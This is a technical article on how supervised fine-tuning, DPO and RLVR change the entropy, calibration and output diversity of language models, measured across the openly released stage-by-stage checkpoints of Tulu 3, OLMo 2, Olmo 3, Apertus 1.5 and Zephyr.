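# Measuring entropy, calibration and diversity across openly released post-training checkpoints

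## Predictor properties and the three stages of post-training

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks where a program can check the result.

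Most developers release only the finished assistant, or no model at all. A few open projects, chiefly Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, also publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) after each stage of post-training. Outsiders can therefore measure how the model's probabilities change from stage to stage. The main quantities are entropy (how spread out the probabilities are), calibration (whether they match how often answers are correct) and diversity (how much the model's answers to the same prompt differ).

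### Next-token prediction and its loss

Pretraining adjusts the weights so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, also called log loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log π(next token | preceding text)

Here π stands for the model. The loss is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.693 nats; if it gave it 0.01, the loss is 4.605 nats. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses add up to the negative log probability of the text.

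On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event happens with probability p and the model forecasts q. The average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. If p = 0.7, the average loss is 0.611 nats for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.765 for a forecast of 0.9. The forecast of 0.9 has a lower loss the 70% of the time that the event happens (0.105 against 0.357), but its higher loss the other 30% of the time (2.303 against 1.204) outweighs that gain. A forecast of 0.5 is also worse than 0.7, with an average loss of 0.693.

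The 0.611 nats are the entropy of the event itself, and no forecaster can get below them. The extra 0.154 nats for forecasting 0.9 are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution P and the forecast Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The same quantity returns below as a penalty in post-training.

The argument also gives a reason to expect calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Moving probability away from its favourite answer on those questions would lower its loss, by about 0.023 nats per question if being right is treated as a yes-or-no event. They assume that pretraining finds such easy improvements, at least where the correction is simple for the network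 to learn. This is a weaker assumption than that training finds the best possible model, so it is easier to believe.

### The base model as a predictor

A system that only predicts should have certain measurable features, called predictor properties. For instance, its probabilities should match frequencies, and its samples should vary roughly as much as the text it learned from. There are two main reasons to ask whether a post-trained model still has these properties.

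The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed in 2022 that a base model is a simulator, an idea Murray Shanahan later developed. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) summarises it as follows. During pretraining, the model never sees the consequences of its outputs and cannot influence the text it predicts. It learns to continue text by any of the many authors and characters in its training data, without being any one of them. Post-training then singles out one character, the assistant. Measuring the model's probabilities can help show whether it still treats the assistant as one more author to predict or behaves differently when the assistant is speaking.

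The other, practical reason is that people use a model's probabilities as forecasts. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of each answer letter can serve as a degree of confidence, and a user who knows that answers given a probability of 0.7 are right seven times in ten can decide when to check them. A post-trained model's probabilities still sum to one, but there is no guarantee that they still match how often its answers are right.

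It is not always desirable for post-training to preserve the predictor properties. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good predictor of human text has to reproduce the misconception at about the right rate, but a good assistant should not assert it in half of its replies. A departure from the predictor properties may therefore be a side effect of training or something the developers intended.

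### Entropy of tokens and of answers

Token entropy measures the spread of the model's probabilities at a single position:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If one token has all the probability, H is zero. Four equally likely tokens give 1.386 nats, or 2 bits, and two tokens at 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.611 nats. The exponential of the average entropy per token is the branching factor, which can be read as the effective number of plausible next tokens. It is 4 for the four tokens and about 1.84 for the two. Researchers average H over the positions of some text, and the result depends considerably on whether the model under test wrote that text.

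Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, define the entropy of a whole answer as the average of −log π(Y) over answers Y that the model generates. By the chain rule, this equals the sum of the expected token entropies along the answer, so small values add up, and 0.1 nats per token over 500 tokens gives 50 nats. They call a model entropy-calibrated when this entropy equals its log loss on human text, as it would for a perfect predictor of that text. They found that in base models the entropy per token rises above the log loss as a generation gets longer, because the model conditions on its own small errors. Instruction tuning lowers the entropy but raises the log loss on human text, and in the largest models the entropy ends up below the log loss.

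Most of the possible texts differ only in wording, so for questions with a definite answer researchers often discard the wording. The procedure in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) is to sample G responses to one question, extract the final answer from each, and count. If answer j turns up f(j) times, its estimated probability is f(j)/G, and the answer entropy is

−Σ (f(j)/G) log(f(j)/G)

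If 24 of 32 samples give one answer and 8 give another, the estimated entropy is 0.562 nats. The estimate cannot exceed log G, where G is the number of samples (3.47 nats for 32 samples), so estimates from different sample sizes are not directly comparable.

A model can have low token entropy but high answer entropy. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the same paper reports an average token entropy of only 0.065 and an answer entropy of 4.878 for a model trained with GSPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model was nearly certain of almost every token, but its final answers still varied widely because a few uncertain steps in a long chain of reasoning are enough to lead to different answers. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found RLVR models whose average token entropy had risen while the entropy of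 their final answers had fallen.

### Calibration and diversity

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Equivalently, the average of (correct − confidence) is zero at each level, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, the confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen letter. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 responses per question and group them by meaning, using string rules or another language model. They take the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence and check whether that group's answer is right.

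The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9, and 80% of them are right. It gives the other 50 with a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of them are right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

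ECE changes somewhat with the choice of bins, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant, SmoothECE. Errors can also cancel within a bin. For example, a model that has 65% confidence in both history and chemistry, but is right 80% of the time in history and 50% in chemistry, looks perfectly calibrated if the two subjects have the same number of questions. A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model is accurate, since one that guesses at random among four options, with 25% confidence in each, has an ECE near zero.

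Diversity concerns several answers to the same prompt. A common procedure is to sample k answers, choose a distance d between texts, and average it over all pairs:

diversity = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ d(y(i), y(j)), for i < j

The meaning of a diversity score depends on how the distance between answers is measured. The distance can be the share of words or short phrases that two answers don't share, the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, or a judge's verdict on whether they express different ideas. Cao and colleagues instead use "diversity" to mean the log loss on reference documents, because they reason that a model with low loss must cover most of what people write.

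For problems with checkable answers, researchers often measure coverage, or pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability s and attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Averaged over many problems, coverage can reveal a narrowing that doesn't show up in single-attempt accuracy. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL, a model trained with long reinforcement learning, with the model it started from on a puzzle that asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals. With one attempt per question, ProRL solved 28% of the questions and its starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%.

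Entropy, calibration and diversity are separate properties, and measuring one does not replace measuring the others. A model that assigns probability 0.99 to the right answer on easy questions, and is right 99% of the time, has an answer entropy of about 0.06 nats and perfect calibration. Falling entropy therefore does not prove overconfidence, since entropy would also fall if the model had learned more facts. A model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", each a third of the time, has 1.10 nats of entropy over its responses and none over its answers. Its responses are diverse by a word-based measure but not by a meaning-based one. Calibration can also fail while entropy changes little. For a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.611 nats, against 0.693 for the correct forecast,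 but its confidence is off by 0.2.

### What each stage does to the probabilities

**Supervised fine-tuning.** SFT keeps the loss of pretraining and changes the text. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the loss is

−Σ log π(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t − 1))

The sum normally covers only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that training this way amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the training examples to the model. At the optimum, the model copies that distribution. If 70% of the examples for some kind of prompt give answer A and 30% give B, the model learns to give A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, regardless of which answer is better.

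An SFT checkpoint is thus still trained as a predictor, but of a much narrower group of authors. Those authors are often other models. In *Tülu 3*, for example, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write the step-by-step solutions for their synthetic mathematics problems. Entropy should fall further at this stage the more uniform the examples are. However, a typical prompt comes with a single answer, and a model that memorised the training set would give that answer a probability of one. The model can learn how much variety to keep only from similar prompts.

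**Direct preference optimization.** DPO starts from an objective with two parts, a reward r for good answers and a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖ref)

The coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference. The optimum has a closed form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. One adds a Lagrange multiplier λ so that the probabilities sum to one and sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, which gives r(y) − β(log(π(y)/ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0. Rearranged:

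π(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum keeps the reference distribution and tilts it towards high reward.

Take a reference that gives answer A 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and let the reward of A exceed that of B by 1. With β = 0.5 the odds of 0.7 to 0.3 grow by a factor of exp(2), about 7.39, and the probability of A rises to about 0.945. The effect depends heavily on β:

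| β | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.794 | 0.509 |
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.398 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.212 |
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.0002 |

If 0.7 was a correct forecast, a forecast of 0.945 has an average log loss of 0.911 nats, which is worse than the 0.693 nats from forecasting 0.5. Entropy can also rise. If the reward favours B by about 0.42, the tilt at β = 0.5 makes the two answers equally likely, which maximises entropy. Entropy usually falls because the reward favours answers the model already gave high probability, or is strong enough to override those probabilities.

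Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading, the tuned model still predicts, in a sense, what the reference model would write given that the text scores well. This differs from predicting which answers are true, unless the reward reflects whether answers are true.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to avoid a separate reward model. It implies r(y) = β log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which people prefer A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of comparisons. The awkward term Z cancels in the difference, and for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d there remains the DPO loss

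−log σ(β log(π(c)/ref(c)) − β log(π(d)/ref(d)))

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The theory describes actual DPO runs only loosely. If one answer always wins in the data, as it does when each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log ratios widens. It has no minimum, so only the limits of training and of the network stop the gap from widening. Because the loss depends only on this gap, both answers can become less likely while the probability goes to text that appears in no pair. Lambert and colleagues also used a length-normalised version that divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. Solving for its optimum in the same way puts the length into the exponent, so a given advantage in reward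 per answer shifts a long answer's probability more than a short one's.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.** RLVR has the same form of objective, with a program in place of the preferences:

maximise E[v(x, y)] − β KL(π‖ref)

The reward v is a fixed number α if the answer passes the check and zero if it fails. The model generates answers during training, and the algorithm makes rewarded answers more probable. Lambert and colleagues start from the DPO checkpoint and set α = 10 and, for the 8-billion-parameter model, β = 0.05.

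Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the answer with the highest reward, even when there are many good answers. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Right-or-wrong rewards are a special case because many answers share the highest reward. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every distribution over correct answers is then equally good, so always repeating one correct solution scores the same as giving all of them in their original proportions.

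A small KL penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero from above, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. In his toy example, the reference model gives five answers the probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. Filtering changes those three to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Entropy falls from 1.57 to 1.05 nats solely because the wrong answers are removed. With the Tulu 3 settings, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by exp(200), so in theory it is measurably identical to the filtered model.

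Real networks cannot represent the filtered model exactly, and Dymetman argues that the training objective then gives the wrong imperfect candidate the higher score. In his example with five possible answers, one candidate spreads its probability over the three correct answers in almost the same proportions as the filtered model but errs 7% of the time. Another errs 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With a reward of 1, the second candidate scores higher when β is below about 0.064. The Tulu 3 settings correspond to 0.005 on that scale. Because the example is much simpler than a language model, it shows a mechanism that could explain lost diversity but does not measure that loss.

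Experiments are consistent with this. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that output diversity keeps declining during training without a KL penalty, and that adding the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on one dataset in two ways, by SFT and by DAPO, a form of RLVR. On the Minerva set of science and mathematics problems, DAPO scored higher with one attempt per question (40.8% to 36.0%), while SFT scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Because the base model and data were the same, the training objective is the most likely cause of the difference.

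RLVR has different objectives in different releases. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a KL coefficient of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model, whereas *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning stage with no KL term. In theory, the last stage is therefore more likely to reduce diversity in Olmo 3 than in OLMo 2, though training length and the choice of tasks also matter.

### Measuring one stage at a time

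The method is to subtract measurements taken on successive released checkpoints. One measures a property M, such as mean token entropy or ECE, in the same way on the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, and attributes each difference to the stage in between. For example, the effect of DPO is M(DPO) − M(SFT). The differences add up to the total change from base model to finished assistant. Lambert and colleagues tabulate benchmark scores this way. On the MATH benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 scored 31.5 after SFT, 42.0 after DPO and 43.7 after RLVR, so DPO accounts for 10.5 points and RLVR for 1.7.

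Comparing probabilities across checkpoints requires holding more things fixed than comparing benchmark scores does. The prompts and the sampling temperature must be the same. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it draws a token, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. The chat template, the set of markers that label user and assistant turns, is a separate problem because a post-trained model was trained to use it, while a base model has had little or no training on it.

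Nakkiran and colleagues applied the method to the base model Mistral-7B and two models derived from it, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated and the DPO model was much worse, as expected if the first two training stages minimise a proper scoring rule and the third does not. Attributing these differences to the stages assumes that nothing else changed between the models. Even then, each difference reflects the effect of a stage only at its place in the sequence. According to *Olmo 3*, for example, reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

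## What Tulu 3, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus release

When a developer publishes only a base model and a finished assistant, researchers can compute only the total effect of post-training. If entropy fell by 0.3 nats per token during SFT and rose by 0.1 during the later stages, the two checkpoints would show only the net fall of 0.2. *Olmo 3* notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no public base model, so even the total effect is unknown.

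Developers release post-training data less often than weights. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found no released post-training data for any of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) attributes slow progress in understanding what each training stage does to the shortage of models with a checkpoint for each stage. It names OLMo as a notable exception and mentions similar series for Instella, a small open model from AMD, and for Llama 3.1.

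The table lists the main public series. Sizes are in billions of parameters, usually written as 7B, 8B and so on.

| Release | Sizes | Order of training | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 | Mistral base, SFT, DPO | closed |
| Tulu 3 | 8, 70, 405 | Llama 3.1 base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | closed |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | open |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7, 32 | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | open |
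| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7, 32 | base, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO, RLVR | open |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7 | base, RLVR | open |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 | base, SFT, RLVR, DPO, charter alignment | open |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 | base, SFT, RLVR, DPO | open |

### Tulu 3

Tulu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. For all three sizes, the Allen Institute published the SFT, DPO and final RLVR checkpoints, along with the training data and code. Researchers can therefore check whether a test question appeared in the post-training data, but not whether it appeared in Llama's pretraining data, which Meta has not published.

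The SFT data consist of 939,344 prompts with answers, about 36% of them mathematics, 15% programming and 12% safety. Another 100,000 come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and GPT-4, and 100,000 come from Aya, a multilingual dataset. Tulu 3 generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it, and otherwise had GPT-4o write a new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs for the synthetic Python problems.

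For DPO, Tulu 3 drew four models at random from a pool of 22 for each prompt and had each write an answer. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one. Of the resulting pairs, 19,444 include an answer from Tulu's own SFT model, and another 96,911 contain only answers from other models. The remaining pairs mostly target general chat and precise instruction following.

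The two smaller models trained on different sets of DPO pairs, 271,409 for the 8B and 334,302 for the 70B. The larger set adds 82,783 pairs built on WildChat prompts that SFT had not used, and leaves out 19,890 pairs about precise instructions. If DPO affects calibration differently at 8B and 70B, the cause could be the data as well as the model size.

The RLVR data are much narrower, with 29,946 prompts in all:

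- 7,473 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K training set
- 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set
- 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as an exact number of paragraphs

None of these prompts is used to reward good fiction or conversation, so any change in the variety of a model's stories at this stage is a side effect of training on mathematics and formatting.

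RLVR also changed the two models by different amounts. In the 70B run, the KL divergence from the DPO checkpoint stayed well below 1 throughout, probably because of a low learning rate, and the average benchmark score was 76.2 before and after RLVR. The 70B DPO and RLVR checkpoints are therefore likely to be similar on most measures, so finding no difference between them would be weak evidence that RLVR has little effect in general.

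The Tulu 3 paper also links to four variants of the 8B SFT checkpoint, each trained without one part of the data: WildChat, the safety examples, the synthetic "persona" examples or the mathematics. Few other releases include similar variants. Researchers can use them to test whether, for example, the safety examples cause a change in entropy that they could attribute only to SFT as a whole if they had just the ordinary series of checkpoints.

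### OLMo 2

OLMo 2 applies the Tulu 3 recipe to the Allen Institute's own base models. The release includes the pretraining data, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. The main pretraining corpus has about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from web pages.

The base models in this family are trained on more than web text. Pretraining ends with midtraining, a short phase on selected data. In the 7B model's midtraining mix, 16.6% of the tokens are instruction data from the FLAN collection and 20.8% are mathematics, most of it synthetic. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that midtraining raised the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.1% to 67.5%. The base checkpoint therefore already shows some of the effects one might expect from SFT. Earlier checkpoints are public, so one can also measure a model from before midtraining to see how much the choice of starting point matters.

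The post-training data differ somewhat by size:

| Size | SFT prompts | DPO prompts | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 866,138 | – | GRPO |
| 7B | 939,104 | about 366,700 | one PPO run |
| 13B | 939,104 | about 377,700 | three PPO runs in succession |
| 32B | 866,138 | – | GRPO |

The smaller SFT set is a later, cleaned version. The Allen Institute removed examples that mentioned a knowledge cutoff date, because these examples seemed to teach the model to invent such dates and to open replies with "As an AI language model". It also removed synthetic math problems for which five generated solutions did not produce a majority answer. The second filter may affect calibration, since it removes many examples with doubtful answers.

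The DPO pairs use answers from a pool of 20 models with permissive licences, and GPT-4o is again the judge. They also include samples from OLMo 2's own SFT models. These samples come from development versions, so the text that DPO treats as the model's own only approximates what the public SFT checkpoint would write.

PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and OLMo 2 initialises this network from a reward model. GRPO does not use such a network and instead compares several answers to the same prompt (16 for the 32B model). The 13B model went through PPO three times because, after the first run, it scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model. The second run used only GSM8K problems and the third only MATH problems. The difference between the 13B model's DPO and final checkpoints therefore combines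 the effects of three training runs with different data. The 1B release includes one RLVR checkpoint besides the final model, which allows an additional measurement within the reinforcement-learning stage.

OLMo 2 also has two generations of assistants. Shortly after the first release, the developers discovered that the assistants' tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, split text slightly differently from the base models' tokenizer. They retrained the assistants and relabelled the old ones as previews. Anyone comparing entropy per token needs the retrained versions, because splitting text differently changes the average per token even if the model's probabilities for whole texts stay the same.

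### One base and three lines in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has 7B and 32B base models, from which the Allen Institute developed three training lines. Base training again ends with separate phases, first 100 billion tokens of midtraining and then 50 billion (7B) or 100 billion (32B) tokens of training so that the model can handle longer texts. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and thinking traces, the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer.

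**Think** models produce a long thinking trace before the answer. They are trained with SFT on examples with such traces, then DPO on response pairs with a large quality gap, then reinforcement learning on prompts from mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. A program cannot verify the answers to some of these prompts, so the "verifiable" in RLVR is looser here than in Tulu 3.

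**Instruct** models answer directly, without a reasoning trace. Their data adds examples of function calling, in which a model requests the use of an outside program. Their DPO pairs include multi-turn conversations, and the answer lengths in the pairs were adjusted to encourage brevity. Answer length affects diversity measurements because short answers have less room to differ than long ones.

**RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. The Allen Institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model and published separate checkpoints for mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general tasks and a mix.

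Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so the Instruct models have been through two rounds of supervised training. The effect of Instruct SFT alone is therefore M(Instruct SFT) − M(Think SFT). Subtracting the base model's value instead gives the combined effect of both rounds. Because the Think and Instruct lines share the Think SFT stage, their results are not independent evidence. If both finished models are less diverse than the base, the whole loss could have occurred in Think SFT.

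RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so M(RL-Zero) − M(base) measures the effect of reinforcement learning alone. In the other lines, reinforcement learning starts from a model that SFT and DPO have already changed. The five RL-Zero versions share a base model, so one can also test whether rewards for code and rewards for mathematics have different effects.

Olmo 3 removes overlaps between the RL-Zero prompts and the pretraining and midtraining data. If a base model has already seen the test questions, reinforcement learning can raise its scores even with meaningless rewards, and one would mistake recalled answers for learning from the rewards. This check is possible because the pretraining data are open. Nobody outside Meta can do it for Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, because Meta has not released that model's pretraining data.

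An effect seen in RL-Zero may differ in the last stage of Think, because the two start from different checkpoints and use different prompts. RL-Zero's base model was also trained on instructions and thinking traces during midtraining, so reinforcement learning does not have to teach it that format from scratch.

The reinforcement-learning runs for the first Olmo 3 Think 32B took about five days. After its release, the developers continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The two releases are therefore an earlier and a later point in the same training stage, and measuring both can show whether a change in entropy continues, levels off or reverses with more training. Version 3.1 also added the 32B Instruct model and new RL-Zero models for mathematics and code.

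### The different order in Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a family of open models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The first version had two post-training stages, SFT and then what *Apertus* (2025) calls alignment. The alignment stage used reward models and a charter, a published statement of the principles the model should follow.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer post-training sequence of SFT, then RLVR, then DPO. The 8B model has a final stage, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which aligns it with the charter. The 70B model stops after DPO. Each stage has its own public repository, and the SFT data and preference pairs are also public. Among the releases of late 2026, it is the clearest case of a developer publishing the whole sequence.

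Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and the two full lines of Olmo 3 all apply DPO before reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a method from the effect of its place in the sequence. If entropy in OLMo 2 fell sharply at DPO and only slightly at RLVR, the reason could be that DPO concentrates probability more than RLVR does, or that the first stage after SFT removes most of the variety that is easy to remove, leaving little for the next. Apertus 1.5 reverses the order, so the large fall should come at DPO if the first explanation is right and at reinforcement learning if the second is.

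There is direct evidence that a stage's position affects how far it moves the model. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on GSM8K problems from an SFT checkpoint and from a DPO checkpoint. Both runs reached the same training reward, but at the same KL coefficient the run from the SFT checkpoint ended further from its starting point, presumably because that model was worse at these problems and had more to learn. RLVR may therefore change Apertus 1.5 more than OLMo 2 simply because it comes earlier in post-training.

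Comparing the two families is still not a controlled experiment. The Apertus 1.5 base models are the Apertus 1.0 models after further pretraining on text, images and audio (4 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B). Their post-training data also differ, and the reinforcement-learning stage includes images. If DPO has the same effect in both families, that is good evidence that the effect does not depend on the order of the stages, but if the effects differ, the order is only one of several possible reasons.

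Xu and colleagues put a round of supervised training on long texts between SFT and reinforcement learning, but they list only one SFT repository per size. Either the base-to-SFT comparison or the SFT-to-reinforcement-learning comparison must therefore include that extra round. The 8B model's preference data contained only online pairs, while the 70B model's contained both online and offline pairs.

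Apertus 1.5 has a chat template setting that switches thinking on or off, so one can measure the same weights in both modes. This is an advantage over Olmo 3 for studying thinking traces, because Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct also differ in their training.

### Zephyr and other short series

In 2023, before Tulu 3, a team at Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7B model trained from Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO, and published the checkpoints from both stages. Lambert and colleagues place it among the earlier open models whose pipelines were simpler and cheaper and whose scores have since fallen behind. The simple pipeline makes it easier to compare SFT, which keeps the pretraining loss, with DPO, which does not, because no later stage complicates the comparison. But Zephyr has no reinforcement learning stage, so it cannot be used to measure the effects of one.

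Short series are also useful when several are studied together. For a study of cooperation between language models, *Coopshift* (2026) assembled 21 public checkpoints: a base, an SFT and an "aligned" model from each of seven families. Besides Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, the families are SmolLM2, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade. A pattern that appears in all seven is unlikely to come from one developer's data. But the aligned models were trained differently. Four are DPO checkpoints, two learned from human preferences by reinforcement learning (InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade), and DeepSeekMath used GRPO. An average over the seven therefore measures the effect of whatever training follows SFT rather than the effect of DPO specifically.

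Such panels also depend on knowing each model's parent, because with the wrong parent, the measured effect of SFT would include an unknown amount of other training. *Coopshift* uses InternLM2-Base as the base for InternLM2's SFT model because that model's documentation names it as the starting point. The problem can arise even in a well-documented family such as Olmo 3. The panel's Olmo 3 entries use the Instruct line, where the step from base to SFT includes the earlier Think SFT.

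### What a released checkpoint is

Some of the released checkpoints are averages of several runs, and developers chose others from many candidates based on benchmark scores. The checkpoints are therefore often not snapshots taken at the end of each stage of one continuous run.

Averaging is common for base models. The OLMo 2 developers ran midtraining for the 7B model three times from the same pretrained checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time, and then averaged the weights:

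θ(released) = (θ(1) + θ(2) + θ(3)) / 3

θ stands for all the weights of a model, so each weight in the released model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the three runs. Practitioners call the result a model soup. The 13B and 32B base models average four runs, three on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. The 1B model comes from a single run. For Olmo 3 32B, the developers averaged two midtraining runs, continued training on long texts, and then averaged the last three checkpoints of that phase. They found no similar gain from merging at 7B and used a single midtraining run for that model.

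No training run passed through the averaged weights. The averaged model's predictions are not the average of the three models' predictions, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The averaged model usually performs slightly better than the models it combines. In tests of six data mixes, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* found that it matched or beat the best single run on each of three general benchmark scores. On 200 mathematics questions, however, one of the six averaged models scored 43.0%, while the best single run scored 60.5%. An averaged model can therefore differ considerably from the models it combines on a particular property, and the developers did not check whether it does so on entropy or calibration.

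Selection is more common in post-training. Tulu 3 repeated SFT with several random seeds, which change the randomness in training but not the data. For the 8B model, five seeds gave average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. For the 70B model, three seeds gave 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Tulu 3 released the best single run at each size because averaging runs brought no consistent gain. At 70B, the best and worst seeds differ by 2.6 points, while the whole DPO stage added 3.6.

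Tulu 3 also selected checkpoints within its reinforcement-learning (RLVR) runs. It evaluated the 8B model every 100 training steps and released the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints. All the Tulu 3 RLVR checkpoints come from before the end of their runs. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, above the released model's 87.6%, but they tended to do worse on other tests, so the released model is a compromise between benchmarks. More training would have changed its probabilities further, and someone with different priorities could have picked another checkpoint from the same run.

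OLMo 2 made similar choices. For the 7B and 13B models, it tried several learning rates, ran up to four seeds with the final settings, and started reinforcement learning from the best DPO checkpoints. Olmo 3 trained four SFT candidates for its Think 32B model with different learning rates, then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and confirming the choice.

A checkpoint from the end of a stage also doesn't show how the model changed during that stage. Entropy might collapse in the first hundred steps and then stay flat, or fall steadily until the end, and the final checkpoints would look the same. Intermediate checkpoints from pretraining are fairly easy to find, but few releases include any from within SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The extra OLMo 2 checkpoint at 1B and the two versions of Olmo 3 Think 32B help a little. Olmo 3 goes furthest, since it describes its release as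 covering every stage and checkpoint. Apertus 1.5 keeps its major intermediate checkpoints as branches of the final models' repositories.

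## Random numbers and guessing games on the Tulu 3 checkpoints

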